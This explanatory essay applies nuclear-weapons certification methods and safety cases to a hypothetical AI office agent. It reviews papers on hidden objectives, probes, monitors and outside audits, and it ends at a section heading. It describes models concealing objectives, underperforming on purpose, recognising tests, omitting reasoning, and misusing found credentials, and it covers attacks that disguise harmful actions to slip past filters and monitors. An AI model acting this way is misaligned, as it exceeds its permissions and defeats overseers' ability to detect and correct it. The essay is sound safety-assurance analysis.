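Before release, the developer could not have known that better instructions would add 12 points, but it could have checked how much its earlier models' scores rose in the year after their release. If the new model is comparable to the earlier ones, its gain has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the largest of n earlier gains. With five earlier models, that chance is one in six. Reducing it to 5 percent takes 19 comparable earlier models, which few developers have.

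Real thresholds seldom allow even a simple calculation of margin. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in words, so nobody can calculate how far below it a model is. A certifier can calculate a margin when a developer publishes a score. Astra scored 99.79 percent on the automated test of malicious instructions. If it had needed 99.5 percent, the margin would have been 0.29 percentage points. The certifier would then need to know how far a new style of attack could lower the score.

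Developers could agree on such numbers together, as the weapons laboratories tried to do. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* reports that joint workshops in 2001 and 2002 helped develop a common approach, with a separate ratio for each key characteristic of a weapon. AI developers would need separate ratios for hacking, biological weapons and other dangers. Quick agreement is unlikely, since the three weapons laboratories still defined uncertainty differently in 2007.

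### Predicting results before seeing them

Weapons scientists trust a simulation more if it reproduces an old explosive test without being adjusted to match. An AI developer can earn similar trust by writing down its predictions before a new test. It might predict the model's score after outsiders have spent 100 hours improving the instructions, or how many attacks by a new team will get past the action filter.

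Suppose the developer makes 20 predictions, each with a range that should contain the result 95 percent of the time. About one result should fall outside its range. If the ranges are accurate and the tests are independent, the chance of six or more misses is about 1 in 3,000. So if six results miss, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, and the certifier can insist on wider ones. Checking the uncertainty in M/U this way takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works.

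The predictions need to cover varied conditions, because a developer could otherwise build a good record by predicting the result of nearly the same easy test 20 times. They also have to be about conditions testers can create. Nobody can stage a real opportunity for the agent to cause a catastrophe, so a good record on ordinary tests would only indirectly support a prediction about that situation.

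### Testing the parts around the model

The military test-flies nuclear weapons without the nuclear explosive to check that everything else works. A developer can similarly replace the model with a simple script that misbehaves on cue. The script might try to delete a customer's files, email a password to a stranger and log in to the payment system. Engineers then check whether the filter blocks each attempt, the monitor raises an alarm and the system shuts down properly. They can run millions of attempts because they don't have to wait for the model to do something rare.

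Access limits are the easiest part to certify. Engineers can check the claim that the office agent has no access to payments by confirming that the payment system rejects its credentials. This evidence holds whatever the model is trying to do, unless the model finds a flaw in the payment system or uses a credential it has come across, as Astra did in OpenAI's simulations. Access limits become less reliable as models get better at hacking, so the certifier should rely on one only if the model's hacking ability is well below what it would need to get around the limit.

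Filters and monitors that use AI are harder to certify. A script contains only the attacks its writers thought of, and the model's own harmful actions may look different. Testers can reduce this problem by telling the model to misbehave in a simulation and collecting the attempts that get past the filter. This method will still miss some cases if models misbehave differently when told to than they do without being told to.

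Testers should also combine stresses, as Sandia does when it spins, shakes and accelerates components at the same time. A filter that works on short tasks may fail at the end of a long one if traffic is heavy and an attacker has hidden instructions in an image. Ten such stresses at three levels each give 59,049 combinations. A developer can run them all in software, although that would be far too many for a machine that tests weapon parts.

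### How far the comparison with weapons holds

In February 2026, more than 60 people who work on nuclear weapons, AI and national security met in Washington to compare the two technologies. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy informative but incomplete. Participants pointed out that governments developed and still control nuclear weapons, while private companies lead AI research. They also thought the effects of nuclear weapons were much better understood than the risks of AI. Several more technical differences also matter to a certifier.

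Weapons scientists have a physical theory that, despite its gaps, lets them calculate what a change in a component should do and then check the answer by experiment. No comparable theory predicts what a language model will do when its developer adds a tool or a customer rephrases a request. Researchers have found regularities, such as the growth pattern that Jones and colleagues used to forecast rare behaviours, but without a theory they can't tell where a pattern will stop holding. Bloomfield (2026) argues in *Understanding* that simplified models can be very useful if evidence ties them to the world, but that data provide no understanding until someone organises them into a coherent account. AI developers have organised very little of their extensive data about their models in this way.

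Weapons laboratories also have an archive of more than a thousand full tests, including failures. *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the scientific basis for assessing the weapons is nonetheless eroding as they age and engineers modify them. AI developers have large records of ordinary use, but each new model may differ from the last far more than a refurbished warhead differs from the original.

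*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, begins to work out mathematically when tests on some tasks can support a claim about others. It shows that, in one setting, the number of tests needed depends on how widely the environments differ, as measured by a statistical distance called the chi-squared radius. Weapons scientists have wanted a similar measure of how close a new warhead is to tested ones. Applying such a measure to the office agent would require knowing what work customers will give the agent, which is easier for a narrow product than for a general one.

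AI systems may be updated faster than they can be certified. Los Alamos takes from January to September to assess designs that are decades old, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute tested two versions of Astra in December 2026 alone. If certifying the office agent took nine months, customers might have moved to another version before anyone signed the certificate. The developer could save time by reusing evidence about access limits and other unchanged parts, but it would still have to test them with the new model.

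Ageing is also much easier to guard against than human attackers. Plutonium changes slowly, and inspecting it does not alter the rate. Attackers look for a model's weak points and can spread a new method within a day. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Opening one weapon of each type a year can reveal slow changes that affect them all, but a yearly check of an AI agent could miss a whole series of attacks.

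QMU has mostly dealt with reliability, which means that a weapon works when used. The worry about the office agent is that it will do something harmful, which is closer to one-point safety, the prevention of accidental nuclear explosions. Engineers can study the points on a single physical object where an accident might start, but an agent that reads emails and web pages has vastly more places where something could go wrong, and an attacker can choose among them.

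The more a system is used, the higher the ratio it needs. For the imaginary warhead, a ratio of 4 meant a failure chance of about 1 in 32,000 if the errors followed a bell curve. If each of the agent's 10 million daily tasks carried that chance, it would fail about 300 times a day. To meet its target of one failure in 3.65 billion tasks, it would need a ratio of about 6.2. If nobody knew how the errors were distributed, it would need about 60,000. No experiment could establish a ratio that large, so M/U is better suited to a single question about the model, such as whether it can take over a network, than to its failure rate per task.

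Even for that single question, the answer applies to every copy of the model at once, as it does for virtually identical warheads. Commercial success also tends to reduce the margin, because the capability that makes a model more useful to customers also brings it closer to the threshold. In a warhead, by contrast, a more powerful first stage improves reliability.

In other respects, AI is much easier to study. No moratorium prevents a developer from running the complete system a million times. Engineers can save the state of a simulation just before a harmful action, change one word and rerun it from that point, whereas weapons designers could never repeat an explosion with only one detail changed. A developer that keeps its old models can try a new test on all of them. Developers can also deliberately train a faulty model to see whether auditors find the fault.

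Developers can record every number a model computes as it runs. Weapons designers never had such a complete record, because instruments at a nuclear test captured only part of what happened inside the weapon. The difficulty for AI is working out what the numbers mean.

### Why good behaviour is not enough

Some researchers think certifiers will have to use this internal evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same results as a model that has none.

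Suppose a certifier thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the office agent has a hidden objective. If an agent with a hidden objective would always behave well in tests, a million clean results are equally likely with and without the objective, so the certifier's estimate stays at 5 percent.

The argument is weaker if concealment is imperfect. If an agent with a hidden objective had a 1 percent chance of revealing it in each independent test, it would pass 500 tests undetected only 0.7 percent of the time. After 500 clean tests, the certifier could lower the probability of a hidden objective from 5 percent to about 1 in 2,900. How informative behavioural evidence is therefore depends on how well models can conceal their objectives, which a record of clean tests can't establish.

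The same problem affects the capability margin. If the model that scored 35 was deliberately underperforming, its real ability could be above 50, and adding more tasks to the test would not reveal this.

Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks from around the world. For each, they compared the model access that checking its claims seems to require with the access outside evaluators usually get. They found none for which evaluators had enough access to check every claim. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and resistance to specified errors. They rated California's SB 53 among the worst. It requires developers to publish reports on catastrophic risk but drops the independent safety determinations that an earlier, vetoed bill would have required.

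These ratings involve a good deal of interpretation. For example, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that such a description means little unless the developer can rule out hidden objectives. They checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. But their main argument about concealment doesn't depend on the ratings.

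They call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, such as a limit on bias, and want laws to state which claims such tests can support.

### Evidence from inside the model

For the harder claims, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence. One comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Researchers record this activity as numbers while the model gives honest and deceptive answers, then find the weighted sum that best separates the two.

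Probes have worked well in some experiments. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. That accuracy would be useful in an audit of a few thousand responses. But the office agent performs 10 million tasks a day, and wrongly flagging 1 percent of them would produce about 100,000 false alarms.

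Another method, activation patching, tests whether part of a model causes a behavior. Researchers record that part's activity while the model processes one input, then substitute it into a run on another input. If the model then stops refusing a dangerous request, that part probably plays a role in refusing. Researchers can also compare the model before and after its safety training to check whether the training produced the mechanism.

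Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial that combines the three. A developer would claim, for example, that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. An independent body would set minimum results in advance. The verifier would then repeat the developer's analysis inside secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, with a fixed limit on computing, such as one day on a single H100 chip. It would publish the outcome even if the check failed.

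One of these minimums is much closer to a QMU threshold than most developers' capability levels are. It requires the probe to have an AUROC of at least 0.95, where AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Goldowsky-Dill's deception probes scored between 0.96 and 0.999 across scenarios, which would give margins of 0.01 to 0.049. If a new scenario could lower a score by as much as the existing scores differ, the uncertainty would be 0.039. The ratio of margin to uncertainty would then be about 0.26 for the weakest result and 1.3 for the strongest.

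The trial accepts only claims that a verifier can check on examples, such as that a model refuses certain requests, and behavioural tests can already examine those quite well. It would therefore not test the most important claim, that the model has no hidden objective. The trial could still show whether outsiders can reproduce internal evidence at all, which they would need to do before anyone relied on that evidence for harder claims.

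There is some evidence that examining a model's internals helps to find hidden objectives. Samuel Marks and colleagues held a blind contest in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. According to Seth and Sankarapu, teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. The result doesn't show how much the tools contributed, because the teams also differed in their access to the data.

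### What internal evidence cannot yet show

Bloomfield and Rushby consider thorough understanding of a system essential when a claim requires very high confidence. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, is still far from providing that understanding. Models store more concepts than they have artificial neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers hoped to separate the concepts with sparse autoencoders, but Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which these did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. They also report that Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models, though Anthropic has continued ambitious interpretability work.

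A probe may also detect the wrong thing. If every deceptive answer in its training data involved money, it might learn to detect money instead of deception. A developer could even train a model to produce the expected probe signal without making the model safer. Seth and Sankarapu consider this risk of false confidence the strongest objection to their proposal. They answer that three different methods are harder to fool than one, but this is true only if the methods fail for different reasons. The same condition applies to the agent's safeguards.

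Model size is another limit. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware can already support probes and small-scale patching on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They call full patching on models with more than 405 billion parameters aspirational. Comparing a model before and after safety training also requires the earlier version, which companies may not want to share.

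The reasoning that many models write before they answer, often called the chain of thought, is a simpler source of evidence. People and monitoring software can read it without special tools. In the AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra's reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognised a reply as automated and treated it as permission anyway, which its actions alone would not have revealed.

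However, the written reasoning may be incomplete. Seth and Sankarapu cite Qingyu Yin and colleagues, who used probes on reasoning models and found that the internal signal for refusing a request could drop sharply partway through the reasoning. The model's output alone would not have shown this drop. If a developer penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, the model might also learn to omit that reasoning without changing its behaviour.

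A certifier should therefore treat an incriminating chain of thought as strong evidence of a problem, but a clean one as only weak evidence of safety. If an agent with a hidden objective had a 50 percent chance of ever mentioning it, finding no mention would lower the certifier's estimated probability of a hidden objective only from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. Reading more of the reasoning would not help if the agent consistently left the objective out.

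*The Open Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that permission to deploy should rest on verifying a specific use, with interpretability as one source of evidence among several rather than the main test. It points out that institutions have long supervised human experts without fully understanding how they think. This is a good argument for certifying a narrow use, such as sorting invoices, but it is less convincing for an agent with wide access, because copies of a model can all fail in the same way at once, which human experts rarely do.

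A developer can also limit what a model can do, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such controls can bound the risk as long as they hold, and they want developers to use both approaches. For the office agent, access limits and filters are currently the stronger basis for a certificate because engineers can test them directly. Internal evidence is most useful for finding reasons to refuse a certificate.

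Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if behavioural tests routinely detected hidden objectives before release, or if trials showed that internal evidence was no better than good behavioural tests for distinguishing a safe model from a deceptive one.

### Mapping where a model can be trusted

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) propose measuring the range of conditions under which both a model's answers and the reasons for them can be trusted. They call this range the competence envelope. They first prove that two models can have identical test results and behave very differently in use.

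Consider two email filters that each give a message a danger score. The sound filter uses the score s. The compromised one uses:

s′ = s + W × v

Here v is 1 if the message contains a particular rare symbol and 0 if it doesn't, and W is a large number. If no test message contains the symbol, v is always 0 and the filters agree on every message. Their accuracy, confidence and any other measure based on those results will be identical. Suppose both are 99 percent accurate in the tests. If 10 percent of real messages contain the symbol, and it reverses the compromised filter's decision each time, that filter's accuracy falls to about 89 percent.

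Someone who can inspect the inside of the filter can find the fault without seeing the symbol, by calculating how much the score would change if v changed. The answer is W for the compromised filter and 0 for the sound one. Shakhovska and colleagues prove that for pairs like this, no method that uses only the test results can tell the two apart better than chance.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that they are common. Testers who happened to include the symbol would also find the fault. Checking sensitivities can fail if the fault is slightly more complicated, for example if the filter adds W only when two rare symbols appear together. When neither is present, changing one alone has no effect, so the calculation gives 0 for both filters. Large language models can contain far more complicated rules than this.

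The competence envelope combines a check on answers with a check on reasons:

K = {ω : C(ω) ≥ 1 − α and F(ω) ≥ 1 − β}

In this formula, ω stands for the operating conditions, C for the reliability of the model's predictions and F for how faithfully an explanation reflects what the model does. The conditions include how far the data have drifted from the training data, how scarce they are, whether someone has tampered with them and how much computing power is available. The certifier chooses the tolerances α and β. As conditions worsen, the envelope ends where either check first fails. If the email filter's predictions become unreliable at a drift of 3 and its explanations become unfaithful at 5, the envelope ends at 3.

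The operating envelope in a certificate lists the uses that the certifier allows, while a competence envelope describes where the system has been shown to work. A careful certifier would allow only uses that fall within the competence envelope. Shakhovska and colleagues built a monitor that detects when a model is leaving its competence envelope, without needing the correct answers. When the model declined to answer in those conditions, its error rate fell by 28 percent.

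Shakhovska and colleagues tested the approach on models that make predictions or classify data. An office agent is much harder to cover, because it takes long sequences of actions and there is no agreed way to measure whether an explanation of them is faithful. The agent's action filter is a more realistic candidate, since it makes one kind of decision and its developer can examine its internals. Outside certifiers could not examine a model's internals through its public interface alone, so the researchers suggest that certifiers work inside the developer's systems or in secure hardware.

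## Building the safety case and having it challenged

The developer of the hypothetical office agent now has test runs without failures, results showing that the agent's abilities fall short of dangerous levels by some margin, checks on its access limits, and perhaps some evidence from inside the model. A signatory cannot add these up, because each supports a different claim. A safety case connects them in one argument that the agent is acceptably safe for the office work its certificate covers. The signatory can then follow the reasoning and see which steps are weak.

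According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers now also use them for military aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case begins with a top claim, which for the agent is that it commits no more than one serious unauthorised action in 3.65 billion tasks. Few developers could run enough tests to check this directly, so the case divides it into smaller claims. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy in which each step establishes a parent claim from the sub-claims or evidence below it. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions are whatever that reasoning depends on without support.

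A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only weaken the support for it. A log of the agent trying to delete a customer's archive without permission would help to rebut the claim that it rarely attempts harm. Finding that the model had recognised its tests would undercut the same claim, because the clean test results would no longer be a good reason to believe it, even though it might still be true.

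A small case for the agent might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts serious harm in at most 1 in 100,000 tasks | 300,000 replayed tasks with no attempt | Replayed tasks resemble customers' work | The model may recognise a replay |
| The action filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 attempts | 3,000 different harmful actions, all blocked | The agent's own attempts would look similar | An attacker may disguise theft as routine work |
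| Monitoring fails to prevent damage in at most 1 in 40 attempts | 120 attempts with the filter off, all stopped in time | Harmful actions take long enough to interrupt | Nobody can recall an email sent to a stranger |

The limits come from the rule of three. Engineers find defeaters by thinking about how each sub-claim could go wrong, often without a systematic method. To make this search more orderly, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, 2025) sorts defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. Such a checklist helps reviewers find familiar gaps, but it may not help with new kinds of failure.

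### When safeguards fail together

If the developer multiplies the three limits, the agent seems to meet its target:

1/100,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/40 = 1 in 4 billion

As before, the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose instead that 1 percent of attempts are disguised as routine business and hard to spot. The filter misses 10 percent of these and catches all the others. The monitor misses half of the disguised attempts and about 2 percent of the rest.

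Both safeguards still have the miss rates in the table, but they now fail together once in 2,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5), compared with once in 40,000 if they were independent. The agent causes about 18 serious failures a year instead of one, although all three sub-claims are true.

Attackers could make this much worse by learning which attempts are hard. The agent makes about 100 attempts a day at the rate in the table. If all of them were hard, one in 20 would get past both safeguards, causing about five serious failures a day.

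A certifier who knows nothing about how the safeguards' failures are related can still set an upper limit on how often both fail. Two safeguards can't fail together more often than the better one fails overall, so at most 1 in 1,000 attempts gets past both. That would allow one serious failure every ten days. To justify a lower figure, testers can run the same attempts against both safeguards and count how many get past both. About 120,000 varied attempts with no joint failure would support the required rate of 1 in 40,000, provided that the test includes enough attempts of the hard kind.

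Developers often cite layers of protection as a reason for confidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that if one layer fails, others help prevent harm or raise an alarm. It also acknowledges that monitoring works better when a model writes down its intention to cheat. A model that had learned to conceal its intentions could therefore weaken two layers at once, because it would be both more likely to attempt harm and harder to catch.

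### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby have developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter way to build cases. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they wrote that existing methods had worked well for traditional systems but were floundering on autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

They want most steps to be deductive, which means that if the sub-claims are true, the parent claim must be true. Most of the doubt then concerns the evidence at the bottom of the case, where reviewers can see it. The agent's case does not meet this requirement, because its three sub-claims can all be true while the agent fails 18 times a year. The developer has to add a side-claim, which justifies a step in the argument. Here it would state how often the filter and monitor fail together, and it would need its own evidence.

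Assurance 2.0 also calls for a systematic search for defeaters, including counter-cases that argue against the main claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies it to an imaginary case with the sub-claim that monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. When reviewers raise a defeater against such a claim, the developer can refute it, change the system or the argument to address it, or accept it as a residual doubt.

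For example, the office agent's developer could hold every email to a new recipient for ten minutes to give the monitor time to stop it. The developer will find it harder to establish whether the model recognised the replayed tasks. If the developer can't rule this out, the signatory must accept or refuse it as a residual doubt. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 excludes accepted doubts from its assessment of the evidence. The evidence may therefore look as strong as if someone had refuted those doubts, so the signatory needs a separate list of them.

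### How much to rely on the model

A certifier also has to decide how much of the safety case should depend on the model behaving well. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a "trustworthiness" perspective, which means trying to assure the model itself through training and examination, with a "dependability" perspective, which means relying on the system around it. They favour dependability but see a range between the two, depending on how far the case relies on the model.

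If the safety case did not rely on the office agent's model to behave safely, the certifier would have to assume that the model attempted harm in every task. Even if the filter and monitor were independent, they would let through 250 serious failures a day. The case would then have to rely mainly on access limits and other controls that engineers can check by conventional means. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building guards in layers, so that simpler software checks any guard that uses AI. For example, the agent's filter might use a language model to assess each email, while a plain rule blocks any email with more than 50 recipients, even if the filter would allow it.

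Complex systems often fail even when every part works as specified, so guards do not remove every danger. Suppose the filter allows any action that a manager has approved, and the agent writes the approval requests. A busy manager may start approving them out of habit. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers miss such failures when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly, and AI that communicates in ordinary language becomes involved in more of an organisation's work than they may expect. The safety case should therefore treat the manager as part of the system.

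### Putting a number on confidence

Each limit in the agent's case holds with 95 percent confidence, so the certifier can be only about 85 percent confident that all three hold. Running 37 percent more of each kind of test would raise that combined confidence to 95 percent.

Other doubts are harder to measure. An expert might be 80 percent sure that the model did not recognise the replayed tasks, but that figure would be a judgment. Multiplying 95 percent by 80 percent gives 76 percent for the case as a whole. A single figure has some appeal because a signatory can compare it with a standard fixed in advance.

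*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. A figure of 76 percent for the agent's case could mean that testers ran too few tests or that the tests were uninformative, and more money would fix only the first problem. Multiplying the confidence in each step also penalises detail. A case with 50 steps, each 99 percent certain, would score about 61 percent, while a vague case with three such steps would score 97 percent. Bloomfield, drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, similarly warns that piling up claims undermines confidence in the overall judgement.

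Engineers often call their confidence "adequate" once they no longer consider any defeater significant. Barrett and colleagues observe that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose their own thresholds. A developer could then decide what counts as adequate after seeing the case, which is as risky as choosing the tolerable failure rate after seeing the test results. Before seeing the case, the certifier should set numerical limits for whatever tests can measure and list the unresolved doubts that would keep it from signing.

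Bloomfield and Rushby also describe bootstrapping, a way to build confidence gradually. If a first release will run for only 100,000 hours, 10,000 hours of testing without failures may be enough, and a failure-free first year then supports wider use in the second. At six minutes a task, though, the office agent running at full volume would accumulate 100,000 operating hours in less than three hours of clock time. The method also needs prior confidence in the design, which nobody yet has for a large language model. They concede that early users face more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable.

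### How AI developers took up safety cases

Two proposals applied the method to frontier AI in 2024. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out arguments a developer could use to show that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety cases could help with both companies' self-regulation and government regulation.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind then included safety cases in their safety policies. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published outlines of safety cases, including one arguing that a model could not carry out serious cyberattacks and another that a possibly untrustworthy model could be kept under control. These showed how such arguments might go, but no one had signed them as safety cases for a product.

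In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, criticised this work for using the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They mainly objected that it treated the case as a justification written just before release. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe by reducing its dangers throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument that it is safe. The AI cases tended to argue that a model was safe because testers had found nothing wrong with it.

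Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning. One published outline cited evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but didn't explain why the evidence supported that claim. They recommend starting with a list of hazards, recording what the developer did about each one from the first stages of training onwards, and naming whoever accepts the remaining risk.

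Defenders of the AI work can answer that the field is new and that some of it does discuss earlier stages, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge. Their example also shows that the method is hard to transfer. Some covert actions remained after OpenAI and Apollo Research's training against deception, and Feakins and colleagues treat these as residual risk. Because the model may have recognised its tests, that risk could be much larger than the measured rate. Careful training records would not remove this defeater, although they could show whether the developer had rewarded the model for gaming tests.

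According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair answer if engineers start the case early and let it change their plans, but a case written after the decision to release would confirm Greenblatt's fears.

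### OpenAI's rule for training

OpenAI moved the argument to an earlier stage, training, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documents would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

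Under the guidelines, a case covers the model's training, sandboxing and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, for example, that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, track whether it recognises tests and set thresholds that would block further progress. This evidence comes from the development stage, which Feakins and colleagues said others had neglected. But the guidelines do not cover deployment, so the office agent would still need a separate case before release.

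The guidelines also require someone from another team to write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the case and independently estimates the risk, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw in the sandbox, undermines the case, the company must start its plan for pausing the affected runs.

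By November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced a safety case process. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, every research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considered the guidelines a great improvement but did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of known risks. Assurance 2.0 has the same problem, because even a systematic search can miss a defeater that no reviewer can imagine.

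### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for it with a Ministry of Defence team between 2001 and 2005.

The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. But the people responsible for the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a box-ticking exercise and looked for documents to confirm what they already believed.

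BAE Systems presented its safety case as complete although about 40 percent of the hazards were still open and 30 percent were unclassified. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported signing it off without having checked it properly. The ministry, as the customer, did not stop it either.

People may make the same assumption about a successful AI product. If the office agent had completed 100 million tasks with no known harm, its managers might regard the safety case as a formality, even though that record is consistent with a rate of two serious failures a week.

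Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers should consider a risk case alongside the safety case, because risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. The suggestion is still sensible, because requiring a second document that argues against approval makes it someone's job to look for problems, as with OpenAI's dissents and the nuclear laboratories' red teams.

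AI could also make the paperwork problem worse, because a language model can write a long, coherent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. Bloomfield warns that people often believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. He suggests giving reviewers plausible arguments with deliberate flaws, or asking them to defend a case without the software that helped produce it. He also proposes a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which decision-makers set out what they understand, what doubts remain and why their understanding is sufficient. These ideas are at an early stage, but the office agent's certifier could easily try the test with deliberate flaws.

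### What an outside assessor must see

An outside assessor who reads only the finished case will miss many defeaters. Suppose the agent had attempted serious harm in three of the 300,000 replayed tasks, and the developer had left out those runs as technical errors. The correct upper bound would be about 1 in 39,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. To discover the omission, the assessor would need the complete test records, including discarded runs, and the freedom to question the engineers who discarded them.

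*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving auditors secure access to a model's internals, its training process, governance records and staff. It also recommends that auditors choose their own measures rather than just confirm those the company selected. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside it before any customer uses the model.

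The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide. The levels rate the audit rather than the system, so a dangerous system could undergo a very thorough audit. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

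AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take still less on trust. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the developer. Brundage and colleagues consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet. Until that changes, a signatory who relies on an outside audit also relies to some extent on the developer's honesty.

OpenAI's own proposals show why access matters. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculated its published perplexity scores on internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

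In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to host embedded assessors from four organisations: Apollo Research; METR, which evaluates advanced models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' inner workings. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess claims that training did not encourage this subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims, which outsiders will check, would serve well as the sub-claims of a safety case.

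Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from talking to OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Critics think this is much less than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, it must involve the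 company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. But an engineer who knows about three discarded runs may be reluctant to mention them if the company must know about the conversation.

### Who appoints and pays the assessor

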